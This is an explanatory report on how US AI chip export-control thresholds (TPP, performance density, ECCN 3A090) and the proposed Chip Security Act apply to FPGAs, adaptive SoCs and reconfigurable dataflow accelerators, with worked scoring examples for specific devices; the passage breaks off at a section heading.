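# FPGAs and Reconfigurable Accelerators under AI Chip Governance Mandates

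## What an FPGA is and what a chip governance mandate would ask of it

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose digital circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture and change again later. Most chips have circuits that are fixed at the factory. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work, can run any program, but its arithmetic units and the wires between them never change. Engineers use FPGAs where ordinary processors are too slow and where sales are too small, or technical standards too unsettled, to justify designing a dedicated chip. Examples include mobile-phone base stations, radar, network cards, medical scanners, and test rigs for chips that are still being designed. Some FPGAs also run AI models.

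The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of advanced AI chips, which its rules identify mainly by a score for peak arithmetic performance. Members of Congress now want to add a governance mandate, a legal requirement that covered chips have technical features for checking or limiting where they are or what they do. The debate has been almost entirely about Nvidia's GPUs. FPGAs do not fit easily into it because of how they are built.

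### The parts of an FPGA

Most of an FPGA is programmable fabric, a grid of small blocks with wiring between them. The most common block is the lookup table, a tiny memory that stores the output of a logic function for every combination of inputs. A table with six inputs, the size in AMD's current large devices, holds 2⁶ = 64 bits and can implement any logic function of six inputs. For example, adding one column of two binary numbers takes three input bits, the two digits and the carry from the column to the right. For the eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, the sum digits are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. A table that holds those eight bits computes the sum digit, and changing the bits makes it compute a different function. Each table has a flip-flop beside it, a one-bit store that keeps the result until the next tick of the chip's clock.

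Arithmetic built from lookup tables takes up a lot of room, so manufacturers embed fixed circuits in the fabric for the most common tasks. The most important for AI is the digital signal processing (DSP) block, which multiplies and adds. In AMD's UltraScale+ generation, each DSP block multiplies a 27-bit number by an 18-bit number and can add the product to a 48-bit running total. Memory blocks keep data close to the arithmetic. Transceivers connect the chip to networks and other chips, sending and receiving data at tens of gigabits per second. Wires of several lengths cross the grid, and programmable switches at the junctions determine which wires connect. The VU13P, one of the largest UltraScale+ devices, has about 1.7 million lookup tables and 12,288 DSP blocks.

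Suppose a designer wants a circuit that computes *y = a × b + c* for eight-bit numbers, the basic step of a neural network. She writes that line in a hardware description language, which specifies what a circuit should do but not where its parts go. Synthesis software assigns the multiplication and addition to a DSP block. Placement software then picks one of the thousands of blocks available, and routing software finds wires to bring *a*, *b* and *c* to it and carry *y* away. After checking that the signals can arrive within one clock tick, the tools write the configuration file, or bitstream. Some of its bits put the DSP block into multiply-and-add mode, and others close the switches along the chosen wires. For a large FPGA, the file is tens of megabytes or more.

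At power-on the configuration controller, a fixed circuit, reads the file from an external memory or a host computer, checks it, decrypts it if the designer encrypted it, and writes its bits into memory cells all over the chip. Then the clock starts. With 3, 5 and 4 at its inputs the circuit produces 19, and it can take new inputs several hundred million times a second. When the power goes off, most large FPGAs lose the contents of those cells and are blank again. (Some makers, Microchip among them, sell FPGAs that keep their configuration in non-volatile memory on the chip.)

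The designer could also have set the tools to avoid the DSP blocks and build the same multiplier from several dozen lookup tables. An FPGA therefore has arithmetic capacity beyond what is built in at manufacture, but this extra capacity exists only if a buyer chooses to build it. A GPU has only built-in capacity. Regulators writing a rule that counts operations per second have to decide how to treat the capacity that an FPGA buyer could add.

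### Three kinds of device, and who makes them

Reconfigurable chips differ in how much the manufacturer fixes. In a classic FPGA, such as those in AMD's Virtex or Altera's Stratix families, the manufacturer fixes the DSP blocks, memories and transceivers, and the buyer alone decides how to combine them.

An adaptive SoC (system on chip) is AMD's term for a chip that combines programmable fabric with fixed processors. Some models in AMD's Versal family also have an array of AI engines, which are small fixed processors that each multiply many low-precision numbers at once. The VC1902 has 400 of them. The buyer loads a configuration for the fabric and compiled programs for the engines. Much of the AI performance of a chip with these engines therefore comes from arithmetic units that are fixed in hardware, like a GPU's.

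Reconfigurable dataflow accelerators go further in the same direction. SambaNova, a Californian company, builds its SN40L chip from 1,040 compute units and 1,040 memory units, and its compiler lays out a neural network across them so that data flows from one unit to the next. Software sets the connections and the order of operations, but it cannot turn a compute unit into a different kind of circuit. These chips can be reconfigured only much more coarsely than an FPGA, and to a regulator who wants to count their arithmetic, they look much like GPUs.

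AMD and Altera dominate the market for large FPGAs. AMD completed its purchase of Xilinx, the inventor of the commercial FPGA, in February 2022. It also sells processors and GPUs, so it has AI chips to defend in Washington, whereas Altera sells little except programmable logic. Intel bought Altera in 2015 for $16.7 billion and ran it as a division. In September 2025 Intel completed the sale of 51 per cent to Silver Lake, a private equity firm, at a price that valued all of Altera at $8.75 billion, and kept the other 49 per cent. Lattice, Microchip, Achronix and Efinix are smaller American suppliers, and China has several, including Gowin, Pango and Fudan Microelectronics.

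### What a mandate could require

Of the four features that come up repeatedly in proposals for governing chips, location verification is the nearest to use. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel no faster than about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of *t* seconds over fibre means the chip is at most 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres away. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The owner can slow the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The method fails if the owner can copy the key, because a different machine near the server could then answer in the chip's place.

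In attestation, the chip signs a statement of its identity and state, such as which firmware (the maker's built-in control software) it is running. Under a licensing scheme, the chip works only while it holds a valid permit. In offline licensing, the permit is a signed file that limits time or the amount of computation, and the chip checks it without contacting anyone. Usage limits restrict what a working chip may do, such as how many other chips it may join in a cluster. All four features need some part of the chip that the owner cannot rewrite or read secrets from. The maker of a GPU controls both its circuits and its firmware, whereas the maker of a classic FPGA controls the fixed circuits and the owner supplies nearly everything else.

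### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the mandate closest to becoming American law, would require less than that list might suggest. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with seven original cosponsors, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga supplied a discussion draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, for an attempt to attach the bill to that year's defence bill, but the attempt did not make it law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote, while *UNANIMOUS*, a release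 from Huizenga's office, gave a count of 42 to 0. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman of the House's China committee praised the bill for "implementing location verification".

The later text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the next defence bill on 28 June is more permissive than that phrase. Within a year of enactment the Secretary of Commerce must require that every covered product carry a "chip security mechanism" when it goes abroad, so that someone can reliably verify whether it has ended up in a forbidden destination. A mechanism can be any of the following:

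- periodic audits or inventories on site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the Secretary trusts, that all its chips are accounted for and under its secure control;
- location checks by timed signals to a trusted server, through secure software or firmware;
- anything else that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

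The first two require only a serial number from the chip, and they would work as well for an FPGA as for a GPU. (The Act calls the company statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to attestation by a chip.) Only the signal-based check depends on what the device can do.

Huizenga also wrote limits into the text. Nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Offline licensing and usage limits seem to fall under the first limit, since both work by stopping or slowing the chip. However, the text does not plainly forbid the Secretary from requiring them under other authority. Because of the limit on hardware changes, an FPGA maker could expect to meet the mandate with software and the circuits already in its chips.

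The text covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them under a handful of export classification codes, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. It explicitly excludes general-purpose processors and network switch chips, but has no such exclusion for programmable logic.

Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act have loosened its timetable. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's version with the original and quotes the March text at length, though Rehman disclaims any legal experience. The deadline for basic mechanisms moved from 180 days to a year. A study of stronger mechanisms, originally due after one year, is now due after two, and the Secretary then has up to two more years to require them but is free not to. The June amendment is softer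 still than the March wording Rehman quotes. The final rule "may", rather than must, make companies report to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. The amendment also ties the requirement to whatever the Secretary has recommended to Congress in a report due after 210 days, whereas the March text demanded verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

Industry has fought the bill. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Foster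 had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Better evidence is Nvidia's announcement at the end of November that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. This largely settles whether software can track a GPU whose maker wrote the firmware, but not whether it can track an FPGA. AMD, the one large FPGA maker known to have lobbied on the Act, joined Nvidia in September in seeking changes to it, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which mentions AI chips but not programmable logic.

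The Chip Security Act moved towards a final vote as part of the Senate's defence bill. Senators declined to open debate on that bill on 14 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. By November the Senate's version included the Act and two other bills on chip exports to China, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not endorsed them. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said that this was the last approval needed to include the three bills in the package both chambers will vote on, and that the bills had changed little. At that point congressional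 leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, but the Act was likely to become law. Eastland described its main requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which matches the choice of mechanisms in the June amendment.

Such a mandate raises two questions for FPGAs and related devices. The first is whether the definition covers them, since it rests on peak arithmetic performance and on marketing for data centres, and the arithmetic performance of these devices depends partly on what the buyer builds on them. The second, if they are covered, is whether the required feature can work on a chip whose owner writes the configuration file.

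## How the export-control performance formula is applied to programmable logic

An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is a code that determines which American export rules apply to an item. BIS created the ECCN for advanced AI chips, 3A090, in October 2022 and rewrote its definition a year later. Both definitions list programmable logic among the chips they can cover. Neither gives a method for calculating the peak performance of a chip whose buyer decides which circuits it will contain, though the 2023 definition allows far fewer possible results than the 2022 one.

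### The October 2022 rule

The original text of 3A090, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips that met two thresholds. A chip had to score at least 4,800 when its trillions of operations per second were multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The entry also required that chips "have or are programmable to have" a combined data rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, excluding volatile memory.

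The word "programmable" fits FPGAs, whose transceivers carry no data until a configuration file sets them up. AMD's VU13P has 128 transceivers that can each send and receive at up to 32.75 gigabits per second, or about 1,050 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. The rule counted that capacity even if a buyer never used it. On one reading, "programmable" also applied to the performance calculation, so a chip could meet the performance threshold because its buyer could program enough computing units into it.

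A note to the entry listed the kinds of chip it could cover, including GPUs, "adaptive processors" and "field-programmable logic devices", the export rules' term for FPGAs and their relatives. A manufacturer therefore could not argue that an FPGA was the wrong kind of product, but it could still dispute the operation count because BIS had defined an operation loosely. For circuits that do not execute instructions, an output computed from *N* inputs counted as 2*N* − 1 operations. Bitwise operations, such as a logical AND, counted as well as arithmetic ones. The bit length was that of the widest input or output.

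These definitions produce very different scores when applied literally to the VU13P. A DSP block that computes *a × b + c* has three inputs and so performs five operations, rather than the two listed on a datasheet, and its running total is 48 bits wide. The chip's 12,288 blocks would score about 2,630 at their highest rated clock speed, 891 MHz. Under the same rule, a six-input lookup table performs eleven one-bit operations. If all 1.7 million tables ran at 500 MHz, they would score about 9,350, nearly twice the threshold. The maker's advertised figure for eight-bit arithmetic yields 306. BIS gave multipliers and artificial neurons as examples of computing units, and officials are unlikely to have had lookup tables in mind, but the definition did not exclude them.

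Three weeks after releasing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered early questions in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). The answers covered fabrication plants, licences and the duties of American citizens working abroad, but did not help exporters calculate performance.

### The comment about programmable chips

When it revised the rule in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) responded to 43 public comments, grouped into 78 topics. Under Topic 22, a commenter argued that programmable chips have "no inherent communications or calculations capability" and asked BIS to explain, perhaps in a practical manual, how to calculate their theoretical performance. The commenter also suggested using measures from BIS's older entries for programmable devices, such as the number of input and output connections.

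BIS did not name the commenter. The main trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), raised many questions about the rule in its January 2023 submission but none about programmable logic, so the comment probably came from a single company or a smaller group.

The commenter's point is sound but overstated. An FPGA leaves the factory with a known number of DSP blocks and transceivers, each with a known maximum speed, and these are inherent capabilities in any ordinary sense. The commenter's description is accurate only for the lookup tables. Under the older measures, anyone could count a chip's connections without knowing what it would compute. But a chip for network equipment may have many connections and few multipliers, so BIS would have learned little from the count about a chip's usefulness for AI.

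BIS replied that it had considered a practitioner's guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, but had decided that a simpler calculation in the rule itself would be better. It gave similar answers to two broader complaints. Under Topic 23, a commenter asked for a formula, and under Topic 24, another pointed out that the industry has no consistent definition of an "operation", and BIS agreed that the measure was ambiguous. Under Topic 20, a commenter worried that the term bitwise operations could cover any kind of data processing and asked about parts for routers and switches. BIS answered that it had never meant to control telecommunications equipment, and the new formula made the term irrelevant.

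In its reply under Topic 21, BIS wrote that it was keeping the data-rate test in 3A090, but the new text of 3A090 published with that reply contains no such test. A test with a much lower threshold remains only in a less restrictive entry. The published text binds exporters, and the reply looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

### The formula since 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old score with total processing performance (TPP):

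TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is that of the wider input to the multiplication. The exporter calculates TPP for each processing unit on the chip and adds the results.

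Suppose a chip has *N* identical multipliers, each of which completes one multiply-accumulate on *b*-bit numbers at every tick of a clock that runs at *f* ticks per second. Together they complete *Nf* per second, so MacTOPS is *Nf* / 10¹² and

TPP = 2*Nfb* / 10¹²

BIS illustrates the threshold of 4,800 with a chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 8 bits (2 × 300 × 8) and one that performs 150 trillion per second at 16 bits (2 × 150 × 16). A chip with several kinds of multiplier gets one such term for each kind.

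Under the technical notes, the rate must be the "maximum value theoretically possible". BIS presumes this is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a "manual or brochure" (the 2022 wording, later misprinted as "annual or brochure"). If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, so their makers can advertise a higher speed on sparse matrices (those with many zeros). For these chips, the exporter must use the speed on dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing.

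The list of covered chip types, now Note 1, still includes adaptive processors and field-programmable logic devices, but the formula treats them more narrowly than the old score did. Lookup tables now count only where they form a multiplier, and the 48-bit running total of a DSP block no longer sets the bit length. The text leaves unclear whether lookup tables in a blank FPGA count. BIS dropped the words "programmable to have" along with the data-rate test, and the entry now covers chips "having one or more digital processing units". A blank FPGA has DSP blocks but arguably has no multipliers in its lookup tables. However, BIS also named programmable logic expressly and asked for a theoretical maximum, which suggests that potential circuits matter.

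### One FPGA counted three ways

The VU13P's calculated performance depends heavily on how the exporter reads the formula. An exporter could use the manufacturer's published performance claim, count the DSP blocks at their maximum clock speed, or also count the multipliers that a buyer could build from lookup tables. Two of these methods can each give more than one result.

| Way of counting | Multiply-accumulates per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP |
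|---|---|---|---|
| Published claim, eight-bit arithmetic | 19.2 | 8 | 306 |
| Published claim, symmetric filter | 21.9 | 27 | 1,182 |
| DSP blocks at maximum clock | 10.95 | 27 | 591 |
| DSP blocks plus eight-bit multipliers in lookup tables | 10.95 + 10.6 | 27 and 8 | 761 |
| DSP blocks plus one-bit multipliers in lookup tables | 10.95 + 283 | 27 and 1 | 1,158 |

Xilinx, now part of AMD, advertised 38.3 trillion eight-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the exporter only has to multiply it by eight, the bit length. The advertised speed depends on fitting two eight-bit multiplications that share a factor into each DSP block's multiplier, which is wide enough to hold both. Separating the results uses some processing capacity, so each block averages 1.75 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle.

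Counting the hardware directly gives a higher score than the eight-bit claim, even though the operation rate is lower. The 12,288 blocks at 891 MHz complete 10.95 trillion multiplications per second, each with a 27-bit input, so the score is 2 × 10.95 × 27 = 591. The eight-bit claim scores about half that because two small multiplications leave much of the wide multiplier unused.

Xilinx also advertised 21.9 trillion multiply-accumulates per second for the largest chips of this generation, exactly twice the rate at which their DSP blocks can multiply. That figure assumes a symmetric filter, a common circuit in radio equipment, in which pairs of inputs share a coefficient. An adder in front of the multiplier sums each pair, so one multiplication replaces two. BIS might well reject the claim as a measure of AI performance, but taken at face value, it is the highest figure in Xilinx's literature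 and gives nearly four times the score from the eight-bit claim.

Counts that include lookup tables depend on assumptions about how many tables each multiplier needs and how fast it runs. A *b*-bit multiplier takes roughly *b*² tables, and the adder for its running total takes about 2*b* more, which makes 80 tables at eight bits. If a designer could use all 1.7 million tables this way and run them at 500 MHz, the chip would gain 21,250 multipliers and 170 points of TPP. No real design would reach that figure, because some tables have to direct data to the multipliers, the wiring runs out before the tables do, and a chip with all its logic active at once may overheat.

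All five results are below 1,600, the lowest TPP at which 3A090 can apply, so the choice of method has no legal effect for this device. It would matter for a larger FPGA with the same proportions, which could score 1,300 by the maker's eight-bit claim but more than 4,800 by the most generous count. In its 2023 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether the thresholds would stay fixed while ordinary chips improved. If they do, the choice of method will determine the legal outcome for more programmable chips.

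### Low precision and the missing maximum

BIS intended the formula to treat different precisions alike by multiplying speed by bit length. This works for hardware that doubles its speed when the bit length halves, as many AI chips do, but not for multipliers built from lookup tables. An eight-bit multiplier needs 80 tables and a four-bit one needs 24, so going from eight bits to four lets the same fabric hold 3.3 times as many multipliers and raises its score by two-thirds.

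With *L* lookup tables at clock *f*, the fabric holds *L* / (*b*² + 2*b*) multipliers. Putting that into the TPP formula gives

TPP = 2*Lf* / ((*b* + 2) × 10¹²)

For the VU13P at 500 MHz this is 1,700 / (*b* + 2), or 170 at eight bits, 283 at four, 425 at two and 567 at one. The figures for the narrowest numbers are too high, because a running total of many products needs more than 2*b* bits, but the score still rises as precision falls. Researchers have built neural networks that work with one- or two-bit numbers, so circuits for such arithmetic have a use, but few buyers would choose them to train a large model. The highest theoretical score may therefore belong to a circuit that would not worry anyone concerned about AI training.

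A GPU's theoretical maximum performance can be calculated from its number of multipliers and its top clock speed. For an FPGA, the maximum is the best result across every configuration the chip could hold. Each configuration has its own mix of multipliers and its own clock speed, which depends on the longest path a signal must travel in one clock cycle. Design tools cannot search every configuration, so a faster design may always turn up later. In 2016, Xilinx described a method of packing two eight-bit multiplications into one DSP block. Chips with that block were already on sale, and the method raised their achievable eight-bit performance without any change to the silicon.

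It is also unclear what counts as a multiplier when the circuit can be tailored to its task. In a trained neural network, one of the two numbers in each multiplication is a fixed weight. A designer who builds that weight into the circuit can replace the multiplier with something much smaller. For example, a circuit can multiply a number by five by shifting it two places to the left and adding the original. Such a circuit computes A × B + C for only one value of B. If BIS counted it as a multiply-accumulate, the maximum would depend on the designer's choice of weights. A weight of zero needs no circuit, which also blurs the distinction between sparse and dense figures that is clear on a GPU.

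These problems shrink as the manufacturer fixes more of the chip's design. On an adaptive SoC with AI engines, only the count for the programmable fabric remains uncertain, and on a reconfigurable dataflow accelerator almost nothing is open to dispute.

### How the fabric lowers performance density

A second measure, performance density, favours FPGAs. It is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. BIS added it in 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of equal combined performance. The area excludes memory dies and includes every logic die in the package that has non-planar transistors, the upright kind that manufacturers adopted around the 16-nanometre generation.

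The two measures together define a strict tier, 3A090.a, and a lighter one, 3A090.b, which lets some exports go ahead after a notice to BIS:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip that scores below 4,800 and whose maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres is outside both tiers.

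Programmability takes up die area because every switch along an FPGA's wires needs memory cells to hold its setting, whereas a GPU's fixed wires need neither. The VU13P's lookup tables alone contain about 109 million bits of configuration memory (1.7 million × 64), and even more bits control the wiring. Wiring, switches and configuration memory fill most of the fabric, and the transceivers and general-purpose connections take up additional die area. All of this area counts in the denominator of performance density but adds nothing to TPP.

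Suppose a GPU and an FPGA are both sold for data centres and both have a TPP of 2,000. If the GPU's die measures 330 square millimetres, its performance density is 6.1 and it falls into the strict tier. If the FPGA needs 700 square millimetres for the same arithmetic, its density is 2.9 and 3A090 does not cover it. In general, 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if its area in square millimetres exceeds TPP / 3.2, a threshold of 500 to 750. From 2,400 up to 4,800, the area must exceed TPP / 1.6, which is at least 1,500. No single die is that large, because chipmaking equipment cannot print dies much larger than 850 square millimetres. However, large FPGAs often combine several dies in one package, and BIS adds their areas together. Density makes no difference for chips with a TPP above 4,800.

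This leniency is consistent with what BIS wanted from the measure. A buyer building a large AI system from low-density chips would need more silicon, more circuit boards and usually more power to do the same arithmetic. However, the measure has a weakness in its numerator, which is the same TPP used in the main test, so a manufacturer that understates its chip's arithmetic performance lowers both numbers.

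### The case for and against published claims

Because the maker's highest claimed figure is used by default, nobody has to work out a theoretical maximum. An exporter can classify an FPGA before shipping it by reading a brochure, and an inspector can check the result years later from the same document, without the chip's confidential design or a laboratory. Every distributor of a given chip also reaches the same result, which would not happen if each hired an engineer to find the best configuration. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and argued that "simpler rules are easier to comply with". There is some protection against understated figures because companies that sell accelerators want to advertise high numbers.

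BIS has since put more weight on manufacturers' figures. It issued a follow-up rule in April 2024, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), and in January 2025 a rule for companies that manufacture and package chips for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to the January rule issued that February, keeps the thresholds and the TPP formula. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. A datasheet from an approved or authorised designer stating the chip's TPP and performance density overcomes the presumption, as does confirmation from the foundry or an approved packaging company that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit rises in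 later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that most AI accelerators use. eCFR's *Recent Changes* (2026) records an amendment on 9 April 2026 to the part of the regulations that contains 3A090 but does not list the entries affected, so the definition may have changed again.

An FPGA's transistor count is a poor guide to its arithmetic capacity. Switches and configuration cells lower the chip's performance density but add transistors. Xilinx reported 35 billion transistors for its VU19P, although the chip has less than a third as many DSP blocks as the VU13P. A foundry making such a chip cannot rely on the 30-billion-transistor limit and needs the designer's figures.

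That dependence is the main objection to the presumption, since the manufacturer chooses what to publish. It can advertise eight-bit arithmetic and leave out the wider multiplications that would score higher, as the VU13P's numbers show. It can leave out the lookup tables, or publish only the number of blocks and their clock speeds without a total, in which case there is no claim to presume from and the exporter must return to the theoretical maximum. The commercial pressure to advertise high figures also weakens where BIS most needs it, because a company with a chip just over a threshold may gain more from exporting it than from advertising higher performance. A claim made at launch does not rise when engineers later find a way to get more performance from the chip.

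BIS could remove most of this discretion without defining a true maximum. It could require exporters of programmable chips to count every fixed multiplier at its full width and highest rated clock, and to use a published claim only where that is higher. Manufacturers already publish the number of DSP blocks, their width and their clock limits, which engineers need to design with the chip, so an inspector could easily check the calculation. For the VU13P, the hardware count would raise the figure from 306, based on the eight-bit claim, to at least 591. BIS would still have to decide whether to accept claims like the one for symmetric filters. The count would also omit multipliers that a buyer could build from lookup tables, a shortfall of at most 170 points on this chip at eight bits.

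## Which FPGAs and reconfigurable accelerators reach the thresholds

Chipmakers seldom publish a chip's TPP, but they do advertise trillions of operations per second (TOPS), and TPP is that figure times the bit length. At eight bits, 200 TOPS gives a TPP of 1,600, the lowest at which 3A090 can apply, and 600 TOPS gives 4,800. At 16 bits, half those rates give the same TPPs.

For data-centre chips, the density limits translate into these die areas:

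| TPP | TOPS at 8 bits | TOPS at 16 bits | Die area for 3A090.a | Die area for 3A090.b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 200 | 100 | up to 270 mm² | above 270 and up to 500 mm² |
| 2,400 | 300 | 150 | up to 405 mm² | above 405 and up to 1,500 mm² |
| 4,800 | 600 | 300 | any | none |

When TPP reaches 2,400, the minimum density for 3A090.b drops from 3.2 to 1.6, which doubles the upper area limit from 750 to 1,500 mm². A large chip with a TPP of 2,300 can therefore fall outside both tiers but would fall inside one if its TPP were 2,400.

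### Scores from the makers' claims

AMD Xilinx's *Versal ACAP AI Core Series Product Selection Guide* (2022) gives separate peak rates for the AI engines, DSP blocks and programmable fabric in the AI Core line of adaptive SoCs. Xilinx's *Versal ACAP AI Edge Series Product Selection Guide* gives peak rates for the AI engines in a line aimed at cars and industrial equipment, and AMD publishes dense and sparse figures for that line's second generation. The figure for Altera's Agilex AGF027 comes from a brief in which AMD compared the chip unfavourably with its own, so Altera might claim a higher one. For comparison, preliminary figures from the server vendor Gigabyte for a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs work out at 17,500 dense eight-bit TOPS per GPU.

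AMD's selection guide for the AI Core line doesn't list die areas, so the last column shows the die areas that would put each device in a tier if its maker sold it for use in data centres.

| Device | TOPS | Bit length | TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Alveo U250 card (classic FPGA) | 33.3 | 8 | 266 | outside |
| Altera Agilex AGF027 (classic FPGA) | 61 | 8 | 488 | outside |
| Achronix Speedster7t AC7t1500 (classic FPGA) | 61 | 8 | 488 | outside |
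| AMD VC1902, AI engines | 133 | 8 | 1,064 | outside |
| Altera Stratix 10 NX | 143 | 8 | 1,144 | outside |
| AMD 2VE3858, eight-bit | 184 | 8 | 1,472 | outside |
| AMD 2VE3858, MX6 format | 369 | 6 | 2,214 | .a up to 374 mm², .b up to 692 mm² |
| AMD VC2802 and VE2802, eight-bit AI engines | 202 | 8 | 1,616 | .a up to 273 mm², .b up to 505 mm² |
| AMD VC2802 and VE2802, 8 × 4-bit AI engines | 405 | 8 | 3,240 | .a up to 547 mm², .b up to 2,025 mm² |
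| Largest AMD Versal Premium of early 2022 | 206 | 8 | 1,648 | .a up to 278 mm², .b up to 515 mm² |
| SambaNova SN40L | 638 | 16 | 10,208 | .a |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 | .a |

The three classic FPGAs score less than a third of the lowest threshold and about a tenth or less of the 4,800 threshold. The U250's chip has the same resources as the VU13P, which scored 1,182 even on the most generous count.

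Every device that scores above 1,000, except the Versal Premium, has fixed arithmetic circuits designed for neural networks. In the Stratix 10 NX, Intel replaced the ordinary DSP blocks with 3,960 tensor blocks, each of which performs 30 eight-bit multiplications per clock cycle. AMD claims 228 eight-bit TOPS for the whole VC2802, of which the AI engines supply 202. The SN40L, a reconfigurable dataflow accelerator, has no fine-grained fabric, and its score is more than twice the level at which die area stops mattering.

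All of these chips are small beside a current GPU. One Rubin GPU has the eight-bit arithmetic of about 87 VC2802s.

### One chip, several scores

The VC2802's AI engines have a TPP of 1,616, only 16 points above the minimum, and at that score the chip is covered only if its die is no larger than 505 mm². But BIS asks exporters to add up all the processing units on a chip. The DSP blocks add 9.1 eight-bit TOPS and the fabric adds 17, bringing the total to 228 and the TPP to about 1,825. Exporters don't need to settle whether an empty lookup table counts as a processing unit in this case, because AMD advertised the sum. The *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022) lists 228 as the highest "aggregate" eight-bit figure for the AI Core series.

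A larger difference comes from a mode in which the engines multiply eight-bit numbers by four-bit ones. Engineers use it for neural networks with weights compressed to four bits. AMD claims 405 TOPS for this mode. The formula uses the bit length of the wider input, which is eight, so the engines' score doubles to 3,240.

AMD's guide does not label its figures as dense or sparse, so an exporter could object that 405 might be a sparse figure, which BIS would disregard. The other rates in the guide suggest that it is dense. The engines reach 405 TOPS at 8 × 4 bits, 202 at 8 × 8, 101 at 8 × 16 and 51 at 16 × 16. Each step doubles the product of the two widths and halves the speed, as one would expect if the chip can divide a fixed amount of multiplier circuitry into smaller pieces. Skipping zeros would add a further gain.

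If the 8 × 4 figure counts, the VC2802 is in one of the two tiers whatever its die area. Even with a die at the manufacturing limit of about 850 mm², its density would be 3.8, well above the 1.6 that 3A090.b requires at that score. A die of 547 mm² or less would put it in the strict tier. BIS aimed to treat all precisions alike, but the formula fails to do so for mixed precision, because it gives an 8 × 4-bit multiplier the same weight as an 8 × 8-bit one, which needs roughly twice the circuitry.

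Number formats cause similar trouble on the 2VE3858, the largest chip in the second generation of AI Edge. Its dense eight-bit rate of 184 TOPS gives a score of 1,472, below the 1,600 threshold. AMD also claims 369 dense TOPS in MX6, a format in which small groups of numbers share scaling factors. Each MX6 number takes six bits on average if its portion of the shared factors is included, and five if it isn't. The score is 2,214 with six bits and 1,845 with five, both above 1,600. However, BIS wrote its definition of bit length for ordinary numbers, which don't share scaling factors.

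The way the fabric is counted could determine whether the older VC1902 reaches a threshold. With every part counted at eight bits, the chip scores 1,405. AMD also claims 112 TOPS for four-bit arithmetic in the fabric. If an exporter uses that figure, the fabric contributes 448 points instead of 232, and the total rises to 1,621. AMD's claims for lookup tables are also higher than a simple estimate. At 80 tables per eight-bit multiplier and 500 MHz, the VC1902's 899,840 tables would add 90 points. To get 232, AMD must assume smaller multipliers, a faster clock or both.

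### Large devices without AI engines

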